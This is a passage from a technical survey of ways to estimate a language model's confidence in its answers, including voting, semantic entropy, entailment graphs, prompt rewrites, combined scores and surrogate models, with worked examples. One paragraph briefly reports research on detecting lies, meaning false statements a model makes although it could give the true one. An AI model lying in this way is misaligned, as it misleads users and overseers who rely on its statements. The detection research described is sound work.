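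Rewarding Doubt's original tests are more encouraging. Training raised AUROC by 0.10 on CommonsenseQA, to 0.64, and by 0.16 on MedQA, to 0.67. But the model's ratings were nearly uninformative on both datasets before training, which left more room for improvement. The final AUROCs are no higher than the reasoning model's on its unfamiliar questions.

### Effects on accuracy

Training for better confidence estimates did not reduce these models' accuracy much. In the original Rewarding Doubt experiment, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training, as expected when the answers receive no reward. On mathematics, RLCR was slightly more accurate than training for correctness alone (65.3% against 64.2%). On unfamiliar questions, the two were about equal, and both were around 1.5 points less accurate than the untrained model, so the loss seems to come from reinforcement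 learning on mathematics and not from the calibration reward. Adding CalibSFT raised accuracy on these questions above the untrained model's.

Most of the computation goes into training. CalibSFT samples 50 replies to each of its 36,915 training questions, about 1.8 million in total, and each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one graphics processor. All these methods also need questions that a program can grade. The experiments covered only models with up to 9 billion parameters.

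## Confidence from agreement among repeated answers

Models trained to state their confidence were much better at it on familiar questions than on new ones. Measuring agreement among repeated answers needs no training, so it can't fail in that way. A model that has learned the capital of Australia should name the same city each time a user asks, while the answers of a model that hasn't will tend to vary. One calculates a confidence score by sampling several answers to the same question, deciding which mean the same thing, and measuring how much they agree.

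### The share of matching answers

The simplest confidence score for an answer is the share of sampled replies that match it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and replies "Canberra" five times, "the city of Canberra" twice and "Sydney" three times. "Canberra" scores 0.5 if only identical strings match and 0.7 if "the city of Canberra" also counts. The 0.7 estimates the total probability of every way of naming Canberra, whereas sequence probability covers only one phrasing and is therefore lower when an answer has several natural phrasings.

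Voting began as a way to get more accurate answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Xuezhi Wang, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled several chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common final answer, which raised accuracy on GSM8K by as much as 17.9 percentage points. The fraction of samples that gave this answer can also be used as a confidence score without further sampling, and many papers call that score self-consistency too.

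The samples can also be used to score an answer that wasn't chosen by the vote. Wang and Zhang, for instance, generate the answer at a temperature of 0.1 and then draw five samples at 1.0 to check it. If the low-temperature answer were "Sydney", its score in the earlier example would be 0.3.

### Semantic entropy

Exact matching is fine for option letters and numbers, but most answers have many possible wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed sorting the answers by meaning before measuring their spread:

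1. Sample $M$ answers to the question.
2. Give pairs of answers to an entailment model, a small classifier that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.
3. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

In the example, the entropy is 1.03 over the three strings and 0.61 over the two meanings, and the difference of 0.42 is due only to differences in wording.

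Requiring two answers to imply each other prevents a vague answer from linking answers that disagree. "Canberra" and "Sydney" both imply "a city in Australia", so a one-way rule could put all three in one group. But the two-way rule can separate answers that agree if one includes an extra detail. For example, "Canberra, the seat of parliament since 1927" implies "Canberra", but "Canberra" does not imply the longer answer.

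The probability-weighted form adds up the sequence probabilities of the distinct answers in each group. If "Canberra" has probability 0.45, "the city of Canberra" 0.15 and "Sydney" 0.30, the group totals are 0.60 and 0.30. Rescaled to sum to one, these give an entropy of 0.64. This form is less sensitive to chance variation in sampling, since a string's probability doesn't depend on how often it was sampled.

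Unlike the vote share, entropy also reflects how the losing answers are distributed. If six of ten samples agree, the winner's share is 0.6 whatever the other four contain, but the entropy is 0.67 if those four agree with one another and 1.23 if they all differ. It isn't obvious that this helps predict whether the winner is right, and in one set of tests it didn't. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the two scores separated different kinds of error on exam questions with two commercial models, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. Entropy also produces one score for the whole set of samples, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" get the same entropy score, while each has its own vote share.

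### The *Nature* study and later tests

Semantic entropy became widely known through *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers tested six open chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets, including TriviaQA, SQuAD, biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems, and sampled ten answers to each question. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe on hidden states.

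The method has held up reasonably well on newer models. Using five samples and the count-based form, Wang and Zhang found an average AUROC of 0.76 across four models and three question sets. But results vary a good deal. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues got only 0.59 on MedQA in a pilot with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy worked best with the weaker models in Wang and Zhang's test. Its AUROC was 0.81 and 0.82 with two Qwen3 models that answered roughly half and three quarters of the questions correctly. It was 0.73 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.71 with GPT-5 mini, which were right almost nine times in ten. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5 mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which would make its answers harder to group by meaning. Alternatively, a strong model may guess less often, so a larger share of its errors are wrong answers it gives consistently or correct answers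 the grader marked wrong. The pattern doesn't recur on HotpotQA or CoQA, so none of these explanations is secure.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) starts from one main answer and checks each of its sentences against the other samples. The original work tried five ways of comparing them: word-sequence frequencies, similarity of embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), automatically generated questions, an entailment model, and a prompt to a language model. In the entailment version, the score for sentence $o$ is

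$$U(o) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{p}(\text{contradiction} \mid y_i, o)$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th sample. If the contradiction probabilities for five samples are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the sentence scores 0.70 and is probably wrong.

This improves on a vote because it scores specific claims, so a long reply can get a high score for its dates and a low one for everything else. Its weakness is that $\hat{p}$ can treat an omission as a contradiction. The formula uses only the entailment model's outputs for "implies" and "contradicts" and rescales them to sum to one. If a sample never mentions the subject of the sentence, the entailment model might give 0.98 to "neither", 0.015 to "contradicts" and 0.005 to "implies". After rescaling, the contradiction probability is 0.75, so a true but seldom mentioned detail can look like an error.

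### Graph and kernel measures

Sorting answers into groups discards most of the detail in an entailment model's probabilities. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun keep this detail by treating the answers as a graph. Each answer is a node, and the weight $s_{ij}$ between two answers is the probability that one implies the other, averaged over both directions. They derive three measures from this graph.

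The degree measure is one minus the average weight over all pairs, counting each answer's pair with itself:

$$U_{\mathrm{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}$$

The eigenvalue measure uses the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well connected the graph is. With $S$ for the matrix of weights and $D$ for the diagonal matrix of its row sums,

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\mathrm{Eig}} = \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_i)$$

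where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. Eccentricity uses the first few eigenvectors of the same matrix as coordinates, which places similar answers close together, and takes the average distance from the centre.

Nikitin and colleagues proposed kernel language entropy in 2024. It also starts from a graph, but Wang and Zhang's version counts "neither implies nor contradicts" as half a match. The method then smooths the similarities along the graph, rescales the resulting matrix so that its eigenvalues sum to one, and computes the entropy of those eigenvalues.

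The table shows the values for the ten Australian answers if the entailment model is perfectly sure of every pair.

| Measure | Value | Meaning in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.42 | Chance that two random draws from the ten samples disagree |
| Eigenvalues | 2 | Number of groups |
| Eccentricity, two eigenvectors | 0.29 | Average distance from the centre |
| Kernel language entropy, strong smoothing | 0.61 | Semantic entropy |

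In this example, all four measures depend only on the sizes of the groups. An answer's degree divided by the number of samples is its vote share, 0.7 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney. The measures differ from a vote only when the entailment model is unsure. With two answers and a weight of 0.5 between them, the eigenvalue measure gives 1.33, which is roughly a fractional number of meanings. Similarly, the kernel language entropy of two answers is 0.69 if they have nothing in common, 0.50 if their smoothed similarity is 0.6, and zero if they are equivalent.

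That should help with answers that partly overlap, but the practical gain looks small. Wang and Zhang tested eleven measures of agreement on open-ended questions, and the average AUROCs ranged only from 0.756 to 0.783. None of the eleven was plain vote share, so the results don't show how much these measures improve on counting matching answers.

### Rephrasing the question

Repeated sampling keeps the prompt's wording fixed, so it doesn't detect when an answer depends on that wording. In 2023 Wightman and colleagues asked the same question using several prompts and scored each answer by how often the model gave it. According to Xie and colleagues, calibration improved with more prompts.

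A rewritten question may drift from the original, however, and then a different answer is no sign of trouble. SPUQ, a method from 2024, allows for this by giving less weight to rewrites that resemble the original less. If $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the original question and answer, and $y_i$ is the answer to the rewritten question $x_i$, the score is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sim}(x_0, x_i)\,\mathrm{sim}(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{sim}(x_0, x_i)}$$

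Suppose three rewrites with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 give the original answer, and a fourth, with a similarity of 0.60, gives an answer whose similarity to the original answer is 0.2. The weighted score is 0.85, compared with 0.80 for equal weights.

In 2024, Pedapati and colleagues also shuffled sentences, removed common words and repeated names. They fed the similarities among the resulting answers to a logistic regression, so the method needs labelled answers for training.

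Wang and Zhang argue that sampling with a fixed prompt mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty, while rewriting the prompt adds information about epistemic uncertainty. This division seems too neat, because a model that lacks a fact often gives different guesses even when the prompt stays the same. In their benchmark, SPUQ, which varies the prompt, had an average AUROC of 0.776, no better than the best measures that leave the question unchanged.

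### Errors the model repeats

If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may give that answer in all ten of ten samples. The vote share is then 1 and the semantic entropy is zero, so the wrong answer gets the best possible score on both measures. Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy as a way to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples, and excluded errors that a model makes consistently because of its training data.

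Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. It gives a more precise estimate of how often the model says "Sydney", but that frequency was already clear. More samples can even make the ranking worse. Suppose a test has half easy questions and half hard ones. On easy questions, the model's answer is right 90% of the time, and a fresh sample repeats it 90% of the time. On hard questions, both figures are 50%. The middle column of the table gives the AUROC of the vote share on this test. The last column gives the AUROC when one question in ten is replaced by one to which the model always gives the same wrong answer.

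| Samples | No repeated errors | Repeated errors on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.537 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.559 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.729 | 0.562 |
| Unlimited | 0.738 | 0.539 |

With only a few samples per question, errors that the model repeats every time tie with many correct answers at 100% agreement. With more samples, almost every easy question produces a stray answer and drops below 100%, while the repeated errors stay at the top. The effect is weaker in real tests, because models also give many correct answers with complete consistency, and those stay tied with the errors at the top of the ranking.

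Measured rates depend heavily on the questions. On TruthfulQA, vote shares were poorly calibrated in the tests by Tian and colleagues, which suggests that models often repeated the same misconception. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues measured this more directly, using MedQA, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with up to ten options). They had models reason five times about each question without seeing the answer options, then matched the conclusions to the options. Even among the questions whose options were easiest to tell apart, all five attempts missed the right option in 10% to 27% of cases.

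When all five attempts at a question were wrong, they still mostly agreed on an answer, though they could fail in different ways, and some cases reflect poor matching of conclusions to answer options. On MedQA, the leading option's share of the vote exceeded the runner-up's by 0.97 on average when the model was right and by 0.79 when every attempt was wrong. The average lead was only 0.33 when at least one attempt was right but lost the vote.

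Vote share therefore barely distinguished questions that no attempt solved from questions the model got right, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.61 across six combinations of model and question set. Stated confidence did somewhat better, at 0.60 to 0.77. Vote share was higher on unsolved questions than on those where a correct attempt had lost the vote 80% to 94% of the time. Abstaining when agreement is low would thus mostly reject errors that another attempt might have fixed, much like the correctness probes described earlier.

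### How many samples are worth paying for

When repeated errors are rare, the first few samples provide most of the benefit. In the middle column of the table, five samples give 85% of the possible gain over chance, and ten give 96%. Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples for one small model, Qwen3-4B, and found that the AUROC of agreement methods generally rose with each increase.

Using more than five samples also reduces ties. Five samples can split into only seven combinations of group sizes, so semantic entropy has seven possible values, and on an easy question set many answers will have an entropy of exactly zero. Ten samples allow about 40 values. Full agreement is also more informative with ten samples, because a model that gives an answer with probability 0.7 will repeat it five times in a row 17% of the time, but ten times in a row only 3% of the time.

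Small samples also underestimate entropy, because they miss rare answers. If a model says "Canberra" with probability 0.7 and "Sydney" with probability 0.3, the true entropy is 0.61, but the average estimate is 0.49 from five samples and 0.56 from ten. A threshold chosen with ten samples will therefore accept too many answers if the system later draws only five.

The cost of repeated sampling is roughly proportional to the number of samples. At list prices from May 2026, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues put the cost of ten samples between 1.7 cents per question (Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMLU-Pro) and 9.1 cents (Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA). A system that accepts only unanimous answers can save money by stopping at the first disagreement. Semantic entropy probes avoid repeated sampling once trained, but lose some accuracy.

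Sampling more answers doesn't guarantee a good confidence score. On 273 MedQA questions, the vote share over ten answers had an AUROC of only 0.64 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.71 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Temperature

Vote shares depend on the sampling temperature. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the leading answer's expected share is 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at 2. At zero, every sample is the same, so agreement no longer measures confidence. A low temperature makes the answers to nearly all questions look reliable and gives many questions the same score, while a high one produces mistakes the model would rarely make in normal use.

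The sampling temperature also has to suit the temperature used for the user's answer. A system that answers at a temperature near zero but samples at 1 measures the spread of a distribution that its users' answers don't come from, though that spread can still predict errors. Wang and Zhang sample at 1.0 and Boubnovski Martell and colleagues at 0.7, so 0.8 agreement doesn't mean the same thing in the two studies. Recalibration on labelled answers can correct the scale for one fixed temperature.

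### Mistakes by the entailment model

Every method that compares meanings is affected by the errors of the model that compares them. In the Australian example, failing to match "the city of Canberra" with "Canberra" raises the entropy from 0.61 back to 1.03, while wrongly grouping Canberra with Sydney lowers it to zero. If five samples all have the same meaning, wrongly separating one from the rest raises the entropy from zero to 0.50.

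Some of these judgements require knowledge that a small classifier may lack, such as the fact that Bombay and Mumbai are the same city. Errors can also build up because the classifier's judgements of implication aren't always transitive. It may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If an implementation compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, the groups can then depend on the order of the answers.

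Replacing entailment with the similarity of two embeddings avoids hard decisions, but it detects factual conflict poorly. Wang and Zhang point out that two replies may have similar embeddings and still disagree about a date or a name. For example, "The treaty was signed in 1913" and "The treaty was signed in 1923" differ only in the year.

### Long answers

Two biographies of the same person almost never imply each other, because each includes something the other leaves out. Semantic entropy therefore puts each sample in its own group, and ten samples score 2.30 whether or not their facts agree. Comparing smaller pieces of the biographies solves this problem.

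For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. LUQ, from Zhang and colleagues (2024), instead scores each sentence by how strongly the other sampled responses support it, and a variant scores individual facts the same way.

Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a graph linking each claim to the responses that support it, then scored each claim by its closeness centrality, which is high if few steps separate the claim from the rest of the graph. Unlike a count of supporting responses, which weights them all equally, this score is higher for a claim whose supporting responses also contain many widely shared claims. This assumes that a response that is right about other things is more likely to be right about the claim being scored.

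Comparing the reasoning as well as the final answers has worked less well than comparing the answers alone. A method called COTA compares each step in one chain of reasoning with the steps in another and uses the proportion that match. However, two sound solutions may use different steps, and two unsound solutions may use the same ones. In Wang and Zhang's tests on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, COTA's average AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

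### Questions with several right answers

Varied answers aren't a sign of doubt when a question has several correct answers, as the English Civil War question does. If a model names each faction five times, all ten answers are right, but the entropy is 0.69, higher than the 0.61 for the Australian question.

No measure computed only from the spread of answers can reliably distinguish an informed model from an ignorant one, because a fully informed model choosing between two good answers can produce the same pattern as an ignorant model guessing between two bad ones. Asking for all the acceptable answers at once removes some of the variety, if the user knows beforehand that the question has more than one.

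### Scoring a reasoning trace from its text

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also look for confidence inside a reasoning trace, using only its text. Their score tests how close the trace has come to one of the possible answers just before the model states its conclusion:

1. The model reasons about a multiple-choice question without seeing the options.
2. A program cuts the trace into overlapping windows of 30 words, each starting 15 words after the last.
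3. An embedding model turns each window and each option into a vector.
4. The program computes the cosine distance $D_j$ from the second-to-last window to each option $j$, and picks the nearest option, $\hat{y}$.
5. A softmax over the distances gives the confidence in that option:

$$c = \frac{e^{\beta D_{\hat{y}}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta D_j}}$$

The slope $\beta$ is negative, so nearer options get more probability. With $\beta = -25$, about the value for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MedQA, distances of 0.30, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40 give the nearest option a confidence of 0.69. The method needs some labels because the researchers fit $\beta$ on questions with known answers, although they describe it as free of supervised calibration.

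The method uses the second-to-last window because the last one often restates the answer. This choice made a large difference on GPQA, where the fitted slope turned positive for both models in the final window, meaning that options closer to the text were less likely to be right. The slope stayed negative on MedQA and MMLU-Pro.

The table compares the AUROC of the trace score, with distances averaged over four traces, with that of the vote share.

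| Question set and model | Trace score | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.64 (ten answers) |
| MedQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.71 (ten answers) |
| GPQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.71 | 0.69 (four answers) |
| GPQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 (four answers) |

The lead is large in only one of the four rows, and the rows aren't strict comparisons. The MedQA vote shares come from a subset of the questions, the Gemini row for GPQA covers only 117 of the 198 questions, and the two methods sometimes pick different answers. In a fairer test, which held the answer fixed and used candidate answers from another model, the trace still led by a median of 0.06.

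It is unclear how much of the trace score's performance reflects reasoning. When Boubnovski Martell and colleagues replaced the content words in Gemini's MedQA traces with codes that changed from question to question, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.67, so a good part of the signal came from vocabulary. The score's advantage also shrank with a different embedding model, ranging from 0.018 worse to 0.039 better than a vote over eight answers. With Llama 3.3 70B, which solved only a third of the GPQA questions, a variant of the score reached only 0.54.

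A variant of the method separated questions that no attempt had solved from correctly answered ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.88, while the vote share did so at near chance. The method could also use much less compute than voting if one trace were enough, but these results all average four or five traces, so they don't show how well it would work on one.

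## Combining signals and using a second model

Agreement among samples misses errors that a model repeats, and sequence probability can be low for a true answer with many possible wordings. Because the two scores fail in different ways, combining them may rank answers better than using either one alone.

The benefit depends on how different the mistakes are. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of $A$, and each follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores among answers with the same outcome, adding them gives

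$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{sum}} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(A)\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution function. Two scores with an AUROC of 0.75 reach 0.83 together if they are unrelated, but only 0.76 at a correlation of 0.8. Adding a bad score can do harm. If the second score were pure noise with the same spread, the AUROC would drop from 0.75 to 0.68.

### Multiplying probability by disagreement

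Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply an answer's negative log probability by its average dissimilarity to other samples:

$$U = -\log p(s \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1 - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, that a small sentence-comparison model assigns to the answer and sample $i$. An answer with a sequence probability of 0.36 has a negative log probability of 1.02. If its average dissimilarity to the samples is 0.3, the uncertainty is about 0.31. If every sample matches the answer, the uncertainty is 0 whatever the probability, so an error that the model always repeats gets the best possible score.

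The researchers tested three base models on TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU and GSM8K. The table gives the average PRR, with at most 50% of answers rejected.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.409 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.437 | 0.471 | 0.494 |
| Product of the two | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| SAR | 0.414 | 0.462 | 0.481 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.439 |

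Multiplying average dissimilarity by the log probability gave the best results for all three models, but it added only 0.01 to 0.04 over dissimilarity alone, which beat semantic entropy by a wide margin. For Llama, the largest gain was on MMLU (from 0.392 to 0.485), where alternative wordings aren't a problem. On TriviaQA and CoQA, dissimilarity alone was slightly better than the product.

Vashurin and colleagues also report results for a setup that uses the most probable of several sampled answers. Some PRRs on GSM8K are close to 1 in this setup, but Falcon's accuracy fell to 21%, from 78% with greedy decoding. The most probable answer was probably often a short, failed solution, which is easy to detect as an error.

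Multiplication was chosen by trial because it worked better on average than adding the two uncertainties. The difference seems to come mostly from scale. The negative log probability of a long answer can be 5 or 10, while dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the sum mostly reflects the probability. Llama's average PRR on the four question sets was 0.424 for the sum and 0.451 for the product. With length-normalised probability, which has a smaller range, the two were almost equal (0.456 and 0.454).

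Another option is to put both uncertainties on a scale from 0 to 1 and take the larger. This flags an answer if either uncertainty is high, while the product is high only if both are. The table uses $1 - p$ as the first uncertainty.

| Case | Probability | Dissimilarity | Product | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer with many wordings | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Guess | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
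| Repeated error with many wordings | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Repeated error with one wording | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Taking the larger value catches the third case but also flags the true answer in the first. Taking the product separates the true answer from the guess but accepts both repeated errors. Neither rule catches the last case because both signals miss it, so catching that error requires another source of information.

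### Combinations that need only text

A model's own judgement of its answer is one possible confidence signal, and users can get it without token probabilities. Wang and Zhang describe three methods that combine this judgement with repeated answers.

BSDetector averages agreement with a self-review. After sampling, the user asks the model whether its answer is correct, and "Correct", "Not sure" and "Incorrect" count as 1, 0.5 and 0:

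$$C = 0.7\, C_{\text{agreement}} + 0.3\, C_{\text{review}}$$

If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample but marks that answer incorrect when it reviews it, the score is 0.70 instead of 1. An answer that the model marks correct scores higher than this if its agreement is above 0.57. The review can therefore move a repeated error well down the ranking, but the error would still pass a threshold of 0.6. If the model marks the error correct, the review doesn't lower its score.

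SteerConf asks the same question under several prompts, which range from telling the model to be very cautious to telling it to be very confident. It collects an answer and a stated confidence for each prompt. If $\mu$ is the mean confidence, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $a$ the share of prompts that give the most common answer, the score is

$$C = \mu \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu} \times a$$

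Suppose five prompts give confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 0.8, the middle factor is 0.85, and the score is 0.54. If all five prompts had given the same answer with a confidence of 0.8, the score would have been 0.8. SteerConf then uses the score to choose which prompt's answer to return, so it can change accuracy as well as confidence.

The method assumes that well-founded confidence will change little under the instructions. But a model's stated confidence may change just because the model follows instructions well. Wang and Zhang suspect this happened with GPT-5 mini, whose SteerConf scores were far too low.

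DiNCo corrects for a model that gives high confidence to several incompatible answers. It divides the stated confidence in the chosen answer $y$ by the total for that answer and its rivals:

$$C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{c(y)}{\max\left(1,\; c(y) + \sum_{y'} c(y')\, w_{\text{unique}}(y')\, w_{\text{contra}}(y')\right)}$$

The final score is the average of $C_{\text{norm}}$ and the agreement among samples. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 for Olympia and 0.5 for Corinth, the total is 1.4, so Olympia's normalised confidence is 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. With agreement of 0.7, its final score is 0.67. If the total is below 1, the stated confidence stays the same.

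The two weights come from an entailment model. The first prevents double counting, so if "Corinth" and "the city of Corinth" are both on the list, each gets a weight of one half. The second is close to zero for an alternative that doesn't contradict the chosen answer. The weights depend on the entailment model recognising rewordings and compatible answers.

DiNCo can catch some repeated errors. If the model always answers "Sydney" with 0.9 confidence but would state 0.8 for Canberra, the normalised confidence in Sydney is 0.53. Averaging this with a perfect agreement score of 1 raises it to 0.76, which makes the error harder to detect. In independent tests, SteerConf and DiNCo both ranked answers better than BSDetector.

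### Borrowing another model's probabilities

All these methods estimate confidence using only the model that produced the answer. A second model can add different information and, if it is open, provide probabilities when the first model's interface does not.

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, took answers from closed models and confidence scores from Llama 2 70B. They used 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA, MedQA and eight subjects from MMLU. Llama answered each question itself, and the score was the probability it gave to the option it chose.

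So the score doesn't depend on the closed model's answer. If GPT-4 chose C and Llama chose B with a probability of 0.9, GPT-4's answer still received a score of 0.9. The method measures how hard the question is for Llama and doesn't account for any disagreement between the two models.

The researchers also mixed the two models' confidence scores:

$$C = (1-\alpha)\,C_{\text{stated}} + \alpha\,C_{\text{surrogate}}$$

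The table shows the average AUROCs, with the weight $\alpha$ that worked best for each model.

| Model that answers | Stated confidence | Llama's probability | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

For GPT-4, Llama's probability was barely better than stated confidence on average, and much worse on TruthfulQA (about 0.54 against 0.67). Llama may have been confident about the misconceptions that the questions were designed to trigger. The researchers emphasise the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, and by that measure Llama's probability beat GPT-4's stated confidence on nine of the 12 question sets.

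The mixture worked mainly because it broke ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half the questions and used only eight distinct values, while Llama's probabilities took 1,456. With $\alpha$ set to 0.001, so that Llama's probability did little more than rank answers with the same stated confidence, the mixture kept 87% of the AUROC gain. Sampling GPT-4's answer and confidence five times gave an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the mixture, but cost more. Adding Llama's probabilities to the sampling-based score raised the AUROC to 0.74.

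### Do models find the same questions hard?

A surrogate's confidence is useful only if questions that are hard for the surrogate are also hard for the model that answers. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by correlating the correctness of each surrogate's answers with the correctness of GPT-4's answers to the same questions. The correlation was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for Llama 2 13B, and the larger model was also the better surrogate.

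If these correlations held on questions where each model had its average accuracy, GPT-4 would be right about 88% of the time when the larger Llama was right, and 53% of the time when that Llama was wrong. For the smaller Llama, the figures would be 82% and 66%. The models find some of the same questions hard, but GPT-4 would correctly answer more than half of the questions each Llama missed.

Llama's probability seems to capture only part of this shared difficulty. Under the same assumptions, ranking GPT-4's answers by whether Llama had answered correctly would give an AUROC of about 0.72, but ranking them by Llama's probability gave only 0.66. The researchers suggest that hard questions spread both models' probabilities over more options, so a low probability from Llama can indicate a hard question even when Llama can't answer it.

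The assumption weakens as the gap in ability between the models grows. Llama's AUROC was 0.71 for GPT-3.5, which was about as accurate as Llama, and fell to 0.67 for Claude 1.3 and 0.66 for GPT-4 as accuracy increased. A surrogate from 2023 would probably be little help in predicting the errors of a current model that answers nearly all of these questions correctly, so the surrogate needs to be reasonably close in ability.

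### Training a separate estimator

A user with graded answers doesn't have to assume that two models share the same difficulties, because a second model can learn where the first one fails. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, propose a method called APRICOT, which trains a small text classifier in four steps:

1. Collect the language model's answers to a set of training questions and grade them.
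2. Convert the questions to embeddings and group similar ones.
3. Compute the model's accuracy in each group.
4. Train the classifier to predict that accuracy from the text of the question and the answer.

If $G(i)$ is the group that contains question $i$, the classifier's prediction $c_i$ minimises

$$\left(c_i - \frac{1}{|G(i)|}\sum_{j \in G(i)} y_j\right)^2$$

If the model got two of three similar questions right, all three answers have a target of 0.67, including the wrong one. The targets are similar to those of the GPT-3 experiment with arithmetic, except that APRICOT finds the question types automatically. The classifier can learn from them which topics are difficult, but not which of two answers to the same question is better. Ulmer and colleagues also tried training on whether each answer was right or wrong, and found that the group targets gave better calibration overall.

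The classifier can also take the model's chain of thought or stated confidence as input. Including stated confidence is sensible even when it is unreliable, because training determines how much weight it gets. The experiments used Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA and CoQA. Such a classifier learns one model's weaknesses on one kind of question, and those weaknesses may change when the provider updates the model.

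*Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the logistic regression described earlier, which predicts correctness from how much the answers change when the prompt changes. On four question-answering tasks with models including Llama 13B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4, it sometimes beat the baselines' AUROC by more than 10%.

More usefully, a regression trained on one model's answers also worked on other models without retraining, as long as the dataset stayed the same. This assumes less than the surrogate method does, because the models only need to show similar warning signs when they fail, not fail on the same questions. A user could therefore train the regression on graded answers from a cheap model and apply it to an expensive one.

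Answers to follow-up questions can also serve as features. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) asked a model a fixed list of yes-or-no questions after it had made a statement, then trained a logistic regression on the replies to predict whether the statement was false. They aimed to detect lies, meaning false answers that a model gives although it can give the true one. Honest mistakes may not affect later replies in the same way, so the result only weakly supports using follow-up questions to estimate confidence.

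### Checking an answer against another model's

Xue and colleagues argue that methods that measure how well a single model agrees with itself may already be close to their limit. According to Wang and Zhang, Xue's group compared the model's answer with that of a second model and found that even a weaker second model added useful information. A related method, MUSE, measures disagreement among several models' predictions and keeps a subset of models that disagree less.

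Comparing the two models' answers can catch an error that the first model repeats, which a surrogate's probability cannot do. If the first model answers "Sydney" ten times and the second answers "Canberra", at least one of them is wrong. A surrogate should do poorly on the same questions as the first model, whereas a model used for comparison should make different mistakes on them.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options. When they agree, their answer is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the first model's answer is right only 44% of the time. Now suppose shared misconceptions lead both models to the same wrong answer on one question in ten, and they answer the rest as before. When they agree, their answer is then right only 78% of the time. Models trained on similar text probably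 share many misconceptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Distilling the model into a smaller one

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, use it to make an open stand-in for a closed model:

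1. Sample the closed model's responses to 100 prompts and keep ten for each prompt that agree closely in meaning.
2. Train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to predict these responses token by token.
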